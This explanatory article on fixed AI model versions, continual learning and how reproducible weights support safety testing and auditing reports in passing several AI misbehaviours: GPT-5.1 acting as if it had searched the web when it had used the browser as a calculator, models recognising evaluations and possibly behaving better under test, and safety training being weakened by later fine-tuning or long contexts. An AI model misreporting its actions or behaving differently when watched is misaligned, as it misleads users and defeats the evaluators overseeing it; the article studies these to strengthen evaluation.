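# Discrete AI model versions as stable objects for safety evaluation

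## What is a model version, and how does it differ from a system that keeps learning?

A model version is a trained AI model that a developer has frozen, named and released. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are model versions. Each consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, which the developer does not alter while the public uses the model. To improve on it, the developer trains a new version and releases it under a new name. Ordinary software has long been released this way too, but fixed versions matter more for AI because nobody can tell from the numbers whether a model is dangerous. People have to test it, and the results stay valid only if the model does not change afterwards. A system that kept learning from its users would change after the test. Some of the optimism about AI risk rests on the fact that today's leading models do not keep learning.

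### Weights, training and use

The numbers in the file are weights. A neural network, the kind of program behind all the large models, is made of simple units joined by connections, and the weight on a connection sets how strongly one unit's activity influences the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful output. *Teaching AI to learn*, an introductory article published by Transformer in January 2026, defines learning as what happens when a model updates its weights.

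Models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Developers then adjust the weights further, using examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens some responses over others. For example, Elon Musk said on 10 November 2026 that the unreleased Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining, was in reinforcement learning and would go to a limited group of users later that week, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

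When someone types a question, the computer runs it through the model's weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. Praising the model for a good answer doesn't change them either, though the company may keep the remark and train a later model on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes this lifecycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After some months, the developer collects feedback, trains an updated model away from users, evaluates it and replaces the old one, a process called batch retraining. The Initiative adds that companies disclose little about how often they replace the weights.

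Because training happens apart from use, a company can postpone training a new model without affecting the models already in use. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next frontier Claude model would start in January instead of November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend, and the security around the weights. The Claude models already on sale continued to run as before.

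### One coding assistant, two different years

The Oxford Martin group illustrates the difference with CodeBot, an imaginary assistant that suggests code to programmers. The following timeline shows CodeBot under batch retraining, with months added for illustration. In January the company trains CodeBot on code repositories up to a cutoff date and freezes the weights. In February evaluators test the frozen model. It refuses to write malware, gives limited help, with warnings, when asked how to exploit known security holes, and writes ordinary code that follows accepted security guidelines. The company then releases it. In March somebody publishes a new programming library, and CodeBot has no information about it except what users paste in. Users' corrections don't change the model either, so a team can correct a mistake one day and see it again the next. Meanwhile the company collects user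 feedback, and in the autumn it trains CodeBot v2, tests it and replaces v1 with it, so each version has its own test report.

Under weight-based continual learning, the year starts with the same training and tests, but from the day of release, accepted suggestions, rejections and corrections change the weights. By spring CodeBot has learned the new library from users' code, and the team's corrections have taken effect. Customers want this, and the Initiative calls the pressure towards it immense. But by June the weights differ from the ones that the evaluators tested. If many of the users are security researchers, CodeBot has learned more about exploiting vulnerabilities. If users who object to a refusal mostly turn out to have good reasons, and the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot now refuses less often. No one attacked CodeBot or decided on these changes. In December there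 is no v2 to test, and no obvious point, whether after a million interactions or ten million, at which CodeBot became a new version.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it can't show how fast a real system would drift. It also assumes that everyone uses the same set of weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, points out that a learning system could instead adapt separately for each user. The company would then end the year with thousands of different CodeBots that had started out identical.

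### Checkpoints, snapshots, versions and aliases

During training, engineers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, most of which never leave the company. A checkpoint becomes a snapshot when the developer freezes it and names it so that people can run or test the same weights again. A version is a snapshot that the developer releases under a public name. In everyday speech, a version name such as "Sonnet 4.5" may cover more than one snapshot, which is why many snapshot names include a date. For example, GPT-4-0613 is the snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4 dated 13 June 2023, and claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is the snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025.

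An alias is a name that the developer points at one snapshot and may later point at another. For example, the short name claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. In the September 2025 edition of its *Models overview*, Anthropic said it usually moved aliases to a new snapshot within about a week of releasing it. From the 4.6 generation onwards, the short names still have no date but stay fixed, and the current *Models overview* describes every Claude model ID as a pinned snapshot. So claude-sonnet-4-5 can be pointed at a new snapshot while claude-sonnet-4-6 stays fixed, even though the two names have the same format.

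OpenAI deliberately changes which model the name "chat-latest" refers to. Software developers who request it get the latest model that ChatGPT offers to its paying subscribers. OpenAI changed the snapshot behind the name on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*. The company recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production use instead.

Each snapshot behind a moving alias is frozen, and the developer chooses the day when the alias switches to a new one. From the outside, this can look like a system that learns, because the same name gives different behaviour in September and in December.

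### Four levels, from frozen to parameter-based

Few AI products behave exactly like the frozen CodeBot, because the software around a model usually lets it draw on earlier exchanges. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore distinguish frozen systems from three levels of continual learning, based on where the adaptation occurs.

| Level | What changes with use | How long the change lasts | Place in products, December 2026 |
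|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Does not apply | A bare model that receives each question separately |
| In-context | The context window, the text that the model has before it | Until the session ends | Practically all chat applications |
| Storage-based | Notes, files or a database outside the model | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, document retrieval, coding agents that keep notes |
| Parameter-based | The system's parameters, chiefly the weights | Across sessions | Research, and a few specialised business tools |

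After turn *t* of session *s*, a system has an internal state *z*(*s*,*t*), which may include earlier questions and answers, stored memories and the weights. Its output to an input *x* is a random draw from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*(*s*,*t*), *x*). In a frozen system, *z*(*s*,*t*) = *z*(0,0) for every *s* and *t*, so the distribution depends on *x* alone. The same question asked in March and in August may get different answers because the draw is random, but the probability of each answer is the same in both months. In-context and storage-based systems change their state but keep the same weights, while parameter-based systems also change their weights.

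Storage-based learning is already common. Hornstein notes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT keeps details about its users, and that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has an "auto memory" for their preferences and feedback. A model's behaviour can therefore change while its weights stay frozen. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that even within one session, accuracy can fall as the context grows, and a model's safeguards can weaken enough for a user to bypass them.

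When the weights are frozen, a user can return to the original model by starting a new session and deleting the stored notes. If a harmful document turns up in an external store, the operator can delete it, but the Oxford Martin group says that no reliable method exists for removing a harmful pattern from the weights. The developer of a model that keeps learning could return to an old snapshot if it had kept one, but would lose everything useful that the model had learned since.

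Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition of continual learning requires adaptation to be continuous and automatic. It therefore excludes one-time fine-tuning ordered by a customer and the release of a new version, since both change the weights after a deliberate decision. By this definition, CodeBot's first year, with its v1 and v2, contains no parameter-based continual learning.

### Why developers still freeze the weights

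The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it has learned across all its weights, so training it on something new also changes the weights that encode older knowledge. A model trained on task A and then on task B may lose much of what it learned on A, and the loss may be sudden. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old training data in with the new. They can also leave the original weights alone and train a small added layer, a method called low-rank adaptation, which suits small changes better than large ones. Both methods are much easier to use in a training run that engineers oversee than on a stream of live conversations.

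*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, measures forgetting in a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as it is given three unrelated tasks in a fixed order: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. The researchers tested it on all three throughout. They subtracted the model's accuracy on each earlier task just after that task's stage from its accuracy at the very end, then averaged the differences, so a negative number means forgetting. The worst forgetting came from a method that left the weights unchanged and rewrote the model's instructions after each stage. It gained almost 40% on the finance questions, then lost nearly all of that by the end of the biology stage. The steadiest method changed the weights, training the model on the new task while keeping it close to its own earlier answers. It was the only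 method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting values.

The result weakens the idea that forgetting alone rules out weight updates, though it covers only three tasks and a small model, which is very different from the traffic of a public chatbot. Developers also have reason to worry about losing control of what the model learns. Transformer notes that if each piece of user feedback changed the weights, bad actors could easily teach the model to be racist. A model's refusals of harmful requests depend on the same weights as its knowledge of subjects like chemistry, so new training can make it forget either one.

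### How things stand in December 2026

No developer appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change while the public uses it. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2 December 2026) described the reasoning models that companies use as unable to learn continuously, so staff have to guide them repeatedly, like new employees. Devotion AI Labs works around this with software that learns how an organisation operates and refines prompts before they reach another company's frontier model. The large developers' releases that autumn were also discrete. Zvi Mowshowitz's mid-November blog post *AI #195* listed Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and two new Google models, Hydrogen and Neon.

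The nearest case in the news is a preprint of 16 November by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own. The researchers gave the model its weights, graded answers to practice maths problems and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. In eight reported sessions of the main experiment, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session began again from the original weights, so the gains never built up, and the model had no public users to learn from. The newspaper found no independent replication.

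Some businesses retrain models on feedback from their own staff or customers. The start-up Trajectory, which Inc. Russia profiled in the autumn, lets a company connect an open model to its applications, gather data on how well the model performs and retrain it automatically, while people stay in control. This looks more like automated batch retraining than continuous learning, and it produces a model specialized for one company. Radical Ventures went further in the spring of 2026, writing that the "self-evolving models" of the AI company Writer periodically fold short-term insights into their weights. But Radical Ventures is an investor in Writer, and "periodically" could describe a series of small batches as easily as continuous learning. Models that their developers update daily or weekly raise harder questions, which come up later.

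Weights that change during use are more common in research. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core, and the module updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. Another Google method, Nested Learning, gives a network fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that stay stable. Google's test model for it had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such methods probably just make a model "forget a little bit less". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was more hopeful and predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic's list of current models gives its newest general release, Claude Fable 5.2 of 9 November, the fixed name claude-fable-5-2.

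## What is the argument that fixed versions make safety testing more trustworthy?

The argument concerns evidence. A fixed version may well be dangerous, but whatever testers find out about it goes on applying after release. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights of a released version do not change while people use it.
2. Every copy of the version has the same weights, whichever computer runs it and whoever is typing.
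3. The weights, the software and settings around them, and the input together determine how likely the model is to give each possible answer.
4. Therefore, when testers measure how one copy responds to a certain kind of input in a certain setup, the result holds for every copy in that setup until the developer releases a new version.

Copies of a model's weights file are identical digit for digit, whereas engineers who crash-test one car have to trust that the factory built the others the same way. If the setup and input also match, a conversation in a test and a conversation with a customer are draws from the same probability distribution, so evaluators can use ordinary statistics to estimate the model's behavior with customers from its behavior in tests.

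The argument depends on weights staying fixed, which is true of today's products but may not last. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seems, Transformer reported. The researchers whose open model edited some of its own weights in November asked, in their paper on the model, for a person to approve every self-made model, according to The Rio Times. The argument also depends on a version's abilities not growing much between releases as people build better tools around it.

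### Who makes the argument

Many of the clearest statements of this argument come from people who expect frozen weights to disappear. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a government safety institute that receives model M from a developer, tests it and writes a report before the public gets M. If M learned from its users, they would soon be talking to M′ and then M″, which the institute has never seen. The Initiative compares this to a driving test in which the car rebuilds its own engine after the examiner leaves.

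Many existing techniques for evaluation and alignment assume a single static base model, according to the abstract of *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk the machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan gave at a 2025 conference and again at Harvard and Stanford in February 2026. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a technical paper on letting released models keep learning, identifies "loss of certification", rather than computing time, as the main drawback. After release, a model accumulates a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to break it, tests of how it works with other software, and increasingly an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights.

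Businesses also value fixed versions for their predictability. Gabe Goodhart, who leads the architecture of IBM's open AI work, said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust", since customers expect what worked yesterday to work today. Fixed weights also explain why tests before release matter so much. An October 2026 opinion article, Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, claims that all safety evaluation happens before release because the weights will not change afterwards. That is too strong, since developers and outsiders also test models that are already on sale.

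Optimists about safety testing like frozen models partly because researchers can restore a model to exactly its earlier state after each experiment, so one experiment can't affect the next. This isn't possible with human volunteers. Some optimists think their argument would hold even without frozen weights, because researchers could let copies of a learning model learn in different test environments and observe how they change. This would help, but months of work for real users may teach a model things that no test environment does.

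Trustworthy tests are also only part of the case for optimism. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's essay *AI is easy to control* drew a critical response, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. The critic would stay pessimistic even if control had an easy technical solution, because of competition and the difficulty of coordinating. Similarly, a company can trust its test results completely and still release the model because a rival is about to release one.

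### What people can do with a fixed version

A sceptic can rerun a test on the same snapshot, and if the result differs, the cause is chance or the setup rather than a change in the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, relied on this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took anonymised conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur after release. Once the model was released, they ran the same grader on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast had been.

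Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were badly off, either because people had started to ask for different things or because the test setup differed from the real service. To find out which, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining gap had to come from the setup. The setup caused the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. If GPT-5.4 had been learning since its release, changes in the model could also have caused the gap, and the researchers could not have ruled them out so easily.

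Repeating a test also doesn't change a frozen model. Chan points out that a continually learning model might adapt to tests it is given repeatedly, until it does well on them without necessarily being good at anything else. The same problem can arise more slowly with fixed versions if a developer trains the next version on the test questions.

Developers can also compare versions. If the inputs stay the same and only the model changes, any difference beyond chance must come from the model. Williams and colleagues used this to predict whether each misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new release. They got the direction right 84% of the time when the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Comparing versions can also show when a problem began. GPT-5.1 was the first version to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a habit the researchers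 named calculator hacking.

Fixed versions also let auditors examine the same model that users get. This matters most after something has gone wrong, because investigators can retrieve the weights that were in use at the time and try to reproduce the failure. If a model keeps learning from users, the cause might lie in its original training, in what it learned from them, or in both, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects that this would make it harder to establish who is responsible. Auditors would also find it harder to look inside a changing network, because interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do, has so far mostly produced methods for networks that don't change.

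Finally, fixed versions let outsiders follow a company's models from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues tested how well someone without access to OpenAI's private data could predict a model's behaviour after release. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a reply in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The method correctly predicted which of two models would do better after release 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the estimated rate was within a factor of three of the real one. The method is imprecise, and the researchers checked it only against ChatGPT, but it lets a university group keep its own record of a company's models, as long as each name keeps referring to the same weights.

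### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers send a version 3,000 independent requests and it handles every one safely. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and for higher rates it is lower still. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

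A popular chatbot might hold ten million conversations a day, and a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures. Even after the clean test, the testers can't rule out that many failures a day, though the real number could be zero.

| Clean independent trials | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures a day not ruled out, at ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
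| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

This kind of testing is therefore unlikely to catch very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. By the same arithmetic as above, the chance of missing it is about 90%. On a service with ten million conversations a day, the failure would happen about once a day.

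The limit also holds only while the weights, the serving setup and the kind of input stay the same as in the test. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials starts again from zero with each new version. Even a small change to the weights can have a large effect. The Rio Times describes an experiment from November 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. That was a deliberate edit by a far stronger model, and ordinary learning from users would presumably be less efficient. Still, a tester couldn't assume that a small change to the weights changes the model's behaviour only slightly.

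If a model learned during the test, its failure rate could change from one trial to the next. A run with no failures would then put an upper limit only on the average rate over those 3,000 trials, not on the rate in the next trial or in conversations a month later.

The same weights can also behave differently in a different setup. The largest error in the GPT-5.4 study concerned calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but after release they found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to the test setup. In particular, they suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that served the public, and they say they have since removed that difference.

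The inputs a model receives change even when the model does not. In the same study, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within the life of one release than between one release and the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions, but users' habits also change with the seasons and the news. Testers also struggle to write inputs that look like real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. In alignment tests, it stated outright in its reasoning that someone was evaluating it in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

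If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, freezing the weights does not fix the problem. Every copy will behave the same way, so the test will reproducibly give a clean result that is wrong. A trick that gets past one copy's safeguards is also likely to work on all the others, and people who look for such tricks are not a random sample of users. The 0.1% is therefore a limit for ordinary use, and testers can infer very little from it about attackers. They deal with attackers separately by attacking the model themselves.

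### The last-mover advantage

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests fairly late, after pretraining has given it most of its knowledge, and then freeze it. The effects of safety training on the weights are still there when the public starts using the model, because no later training has overwritten them. Alignment researchers call this the last-mover advantage.

Later training can undo much of a model's earlier training. Chan's slides quote a finding that fine-tuning a model on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken its safety training. They also cite Jack Morris, who trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on a small collection of web text. The result behaved like a base model, one that has only been through pretraining. Chan counts such fine-tuning as a weak form of continual learning. Both examples are deliberate training runs, so they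 don't show how quickly learning from everyday conversations would have the same effect. Chan describes safety training as massive and expensive, so a developer could not simply repeat it every evening to repair the damage.

Fixing a model at release also lets developers control the last of its training. Before release, they can look through the training tasks and remove those that reward cheating. They would lose that control over a model that kept learning on the job. If a company used it to sell insurance and rewarded it for sales, it might well become more misleading, as human salespeople sometimes do on commission.

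Developers can also leave dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, out of the pretraining data. A user may still paste that material into a session with a frozen model, but only as much as fits, and the model's weights don't change. A model that keeps learning during use could retain the material permanently. A malicious user could supply it in small pieces that each look innocent, which is much harder to catch than a whole dataset uploaded to a fine-tuning service.

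The advantage has limits. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can train them further and become the last mover, as Morris did. A user's message also reaches the model after training is over, and people exploit this to talk a model out of its refusals. But a message doesn't change the weights, so its effect can be undone and doesn't reach other users' copies.

### The objection that frozen models go stale

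People who work on systems that act in a changing world often see a frozen model as a defect. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system trained by reinforcement learning should keep learning after release if the world is too complicated for it to master beforehand and it still receives a reward signal. Their argument concerns policies, the rules by which a system picks its actions. A fixed policy falls behind because the system's own actions alter its surroundings, the surroundings change anyway, people revise what they want from it, and situations come up that no training covered. Their example is an industrial robot arm that repeats one task for years and loses accuracy as its joints wear out, although its program stays the same. Performance falls until somebody retrains the system, then recovers and falls again.

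From this they conclude that fixed policies are "not a viably safer alternative". Either the policy degrades in ways that may be unsafe, or people have to step in, which they think brings its own safety risks. As evidence that continued learning works, they cite the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 let its system for matching drivers with riders learn from results as they came in. Lyft estimated that this increased revenue by over $30 million a year. They also cite Cursor Tab, a code suggestion tool that its developers retrain on users' reactions several times a day. The retrained tool showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

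Both are real achievements, but neither measures harm. The claim about safety is also narrow, because Behdin and colleagues restrict their position to cases where a trustworthy reward signal exists. Lyft, for example, knows whether a ride took place. A company that runs a general chatbot has no such signal for safety, because a user who gets help with something dangerous may be pleased with the answer. If the model learned from that approval, it would refuse less and less often, like the imaginary CodeBot.

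Their practical advice also relies on fixed versions. They tell companies to keep a fallback policy that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly. The fallback is useful because somebody has tested it and it hasn't changed since. Lyft ran long experiments that switched back and forth between its old and new systems before it introduced the new one worldwide. Its engineers remarked that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself.

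The two sides disagree about the role of people. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to adapt, but they object that human experts decide when it happens and what changes, so the system can only improve as fast as the experts notice things. Safety testers use that delay to do their testing. Which view is right depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a bad update at a ride-hailing company makes some riders wait longer, waiting for approval is probably the greater loss. The delay is a small loss if an update might teach a widely used model to help with cyberattacks.

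The objection is partly right, because test results for a frozen model can become outdated even though the model doesn't change. Suppose that in June somebody finds a serious security hole in a popular programming library. A coding assistant frozen in January will go on recommending the library, and its January test report will still show that it writes secure code, even though the testers made no mistake. They can write a new test and run it on the same model, which might take an afternoon. The result then applies to every copy, and the developer can warn users or add an instruction to avoid the library. With a learning system, some copies may have learned about the hole and others not, and the testers would first have to work out which ones had.

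### What continual learning might do for safety

Continual learning could itself improve safety, most obviously by making corrections faster. When a frozen model misbehaves in a situation its developer didn't foresee, the developer usually adds a line to the model's standing instructions and waits for the next version to fix the problem properly. A model that could learn while deployed might get corrective training within hours, and the correction would last. Behdin and colleagues add that such a model could adapt to new safety rules and laws without being retrained from scratch.

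But a quick way to update the weights could teach the model bad lessons as well as good ones, and each correction would make the earlier test results a little less reliable. It is also unclear whether a method that teaches skills well would teach restraint equally well. Developers of frozen models already have fast remedies that leave the weights unchanged. Chan lists classifiers, which are small programs that check requests or answers, and probes, which read a model's internal activity. The probes perform about as well as classifiers that are themselves language models, using a fraction of the compute. Chan doubts that such tools are sufficient alone, and they mostly catch bad answers rather than make the model less likely to produce them, but catching them is usually what matters for an urgent problem.

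Another possible benefit is memory that people can read. If an AI agent keeps its lessons as notes in plain English, a supervisor can read what it has concluded about its job, its users or its own goals. These notes may be harder to fake than the agent's answers to questions. An agent that remembered its past work in detail could also explain its actions better, provided that it was honest. Today's reasoning models often no longer have access to their earlier reasoning when someone asks for an explanation.

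This is a good argument for notes, but not against frozen weights, because a developer can freeze the weights and still let the agent write as many notes as it likes. Keeping the lessons in notes also lets people read them, which they couldn't do if the lessons were in the weights. Notes do complicate testing. An agent with six months of notes may behave differently from the one tested on its first day, so testers can't infer from 3,000 clean trials without notes how it will behave with them. Testers can invent six months of notes, but it is much harder to invent the long chain of events that would have led a real agent to write them.

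## Can outsiders tell which model they tested, and test it again?

The case for fixed versions depends on testers knowing which version they tested. A developer's own staff can look up the file of weights, but outsiders mostly reach a model by name over the internet. Their results stay useful only if the same name leads to the same model next month, and tests before release protect the public only if the public gets the model that was tested. Both conditions have failed in well-known cases, though outsiders have become better at noticing such failures.

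### Why the same weights can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If only two tokens are possible and one scores higher by δ, the probability of drawing that token at temperature *T* is 1/(1 + e^(−δ/*T*)). When δ = 1, it is drawn 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 99.995% of the time at *T* = 0.1. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same weights should answer the same question in the same words every time.

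Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

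The differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The order varies because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. A tester's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the service is, which the tester can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines Lab found that a server given exactly the same set of requests twice produces exactly the same output. It also found that the unpredictable timing of a chip's parallel parts, which many engineers thought was the cause, plays no part when a language model answers questions.

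When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to run 1,000 short requests on a smaller Qwen model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program that many companies use to run models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that the number and type of chips also change the answers. Reasoning models are affected most, because a rounding difference in an early token can redirect a long chain of reasoning and change the final answer.

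Rounding is a small problem for most safety tests, because testers who count failures over thousands of random draws already expect the wording to vary, and rounding adds little to that variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks and found that the probabilities of its possible replies fluctuated around steady averages. Rounding matters more to someone trying to reproduce a particular failure, such as an agent's long run of actions that ended in a break-in. Even with the original weights and input, the agent may act differently near the start and never reach the break-in. Investigators may have to repeat the run many times and count how often the break-in happens.

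Providers can also save money by quantising a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model takes up less memory. Moving from 32 bits per weight to 16 usually makes very little difference to the answers, but 8 or 4 bits can make the model less capable. Companies often sell the quantised copy under the original name, even though its weights are slightly different.

### Identifying weights exactly

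Anyone who can download a model can check its identity with a cryptographic hash. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a way to construct a second file with the same string. If testers print the hash of the weights in their report, a reader can download the model, compute its hash and compare the two. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, shows a hash beside each large file.

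Comparing hashes is stricter than most testers need, because a 16-bit copy that behaves almost exactly like the 32-bit original has an entirely different hash. Large models also come as dozens of files, each with its own hash, so a report has to list them all. A hash covers only the files, so two people with matching hashes can still see different behaviour if they use different temperatures or standing instructions.

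People who use a closed model through an API, the interface that lets software send it requests, never receive the weights file, so they can't hash it. The company could publish the hash, but users would have to trust that it belonged to the model answering them, because the text of an answer doesn't reveal which file produced it.

### Telling models apart by their answers

Outsiders can, however, compare answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for whether a provider has altered an open model. The auditor sends 25 prompts to both a trusted copy of the model and the provider, ten times each on average. The auditor then scores each pair of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which the two texts agree. The distance between the two models is *a* + *b* − 2*c*, where *a* is the average score for pairs of trusted answers,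 *b* for pairs of the provider's answers, and *c* for mixed pairs. If the models are the same, mixed pairs agree about as often as the others and the distance is close to zero. To see how large a distance can arise by chance, the auditor calculates it many times for samples that all come from the trusted copy.

The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. Across several kinds of quantisation and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text), the test caught the alteration in a median of 77.4% of trials, though it was much weaker at telling 16-bit copies from 32-bit ones. It caught every swap of one model for another, except between some pairs of Llama models, where it caught roughly three-quarters. When a Llama model was fine-tuned on a thousand examples of code, the test also detected a change in how it continued paragraphs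 from Wikipedia. This supports the worry that training a model on one subject changes its behaviour on others.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models, from nine companies. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, but 11 endpoints still gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and the answers from its Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any technique that would alter the answers. Auditing one endpoint cost less than a dollar for each set of prompts. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and Liang, a coauthor, disclosed in the paper that he co-founded the company. According to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

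A provider can fail a test without cheating, for example because of quantisation or a badly implemented setting. Honest providers also differ in temperature, in penalties for repeating words and in hidden instructions, so an auditor needs a more lenient threshold to pass them all. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examined whether tests with such a threshold could still catch a provider that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. In controlled trials with 200 requests, neither the 2024 test nor a newer one ever caught the cheating.

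Their method runs the claimed model on the auditor's computer and calculates how improbable each answer would be if that model had written it. The auditor adjusts for temperature across the whole batch, which removes most of the variation among honest providers, and then counts the answers that are still far too improbable. With 200 requests, the method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. At 26 endpoints, it wrongly flagged honest providers no more than 6.9% of the time. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

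The method did worst on the swap that matters most for versions, replacing a model with an earlier release. The researchers mixed answers from Qwen3.6-27B into those of Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size. With typical user settings, the method never caught 10% substitution when the earlier model's answers came from its developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. When they came from another provider, it caught the substitution 93% of the time. A customer who has read a safety report on the new version would want to know if the old one was answering some requests, but a test that reliably spots an unrelated model may miss this.

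Auditors can also compare agents by the tools they choose. *AgentProv* (2026) puts the model into fixed situations, records how often it picks each tool and compares the pattern with a trusted reference. Small changes to the prompt rarely affect the choice, and the test told apart all 630 pairs of checkpoints it was tried on. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model or earlier access to it, which a new customer of a closed model doesn't have. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually have only the same access as any user, and have to check the answers afterwards without control over the sampling or access to internal records.

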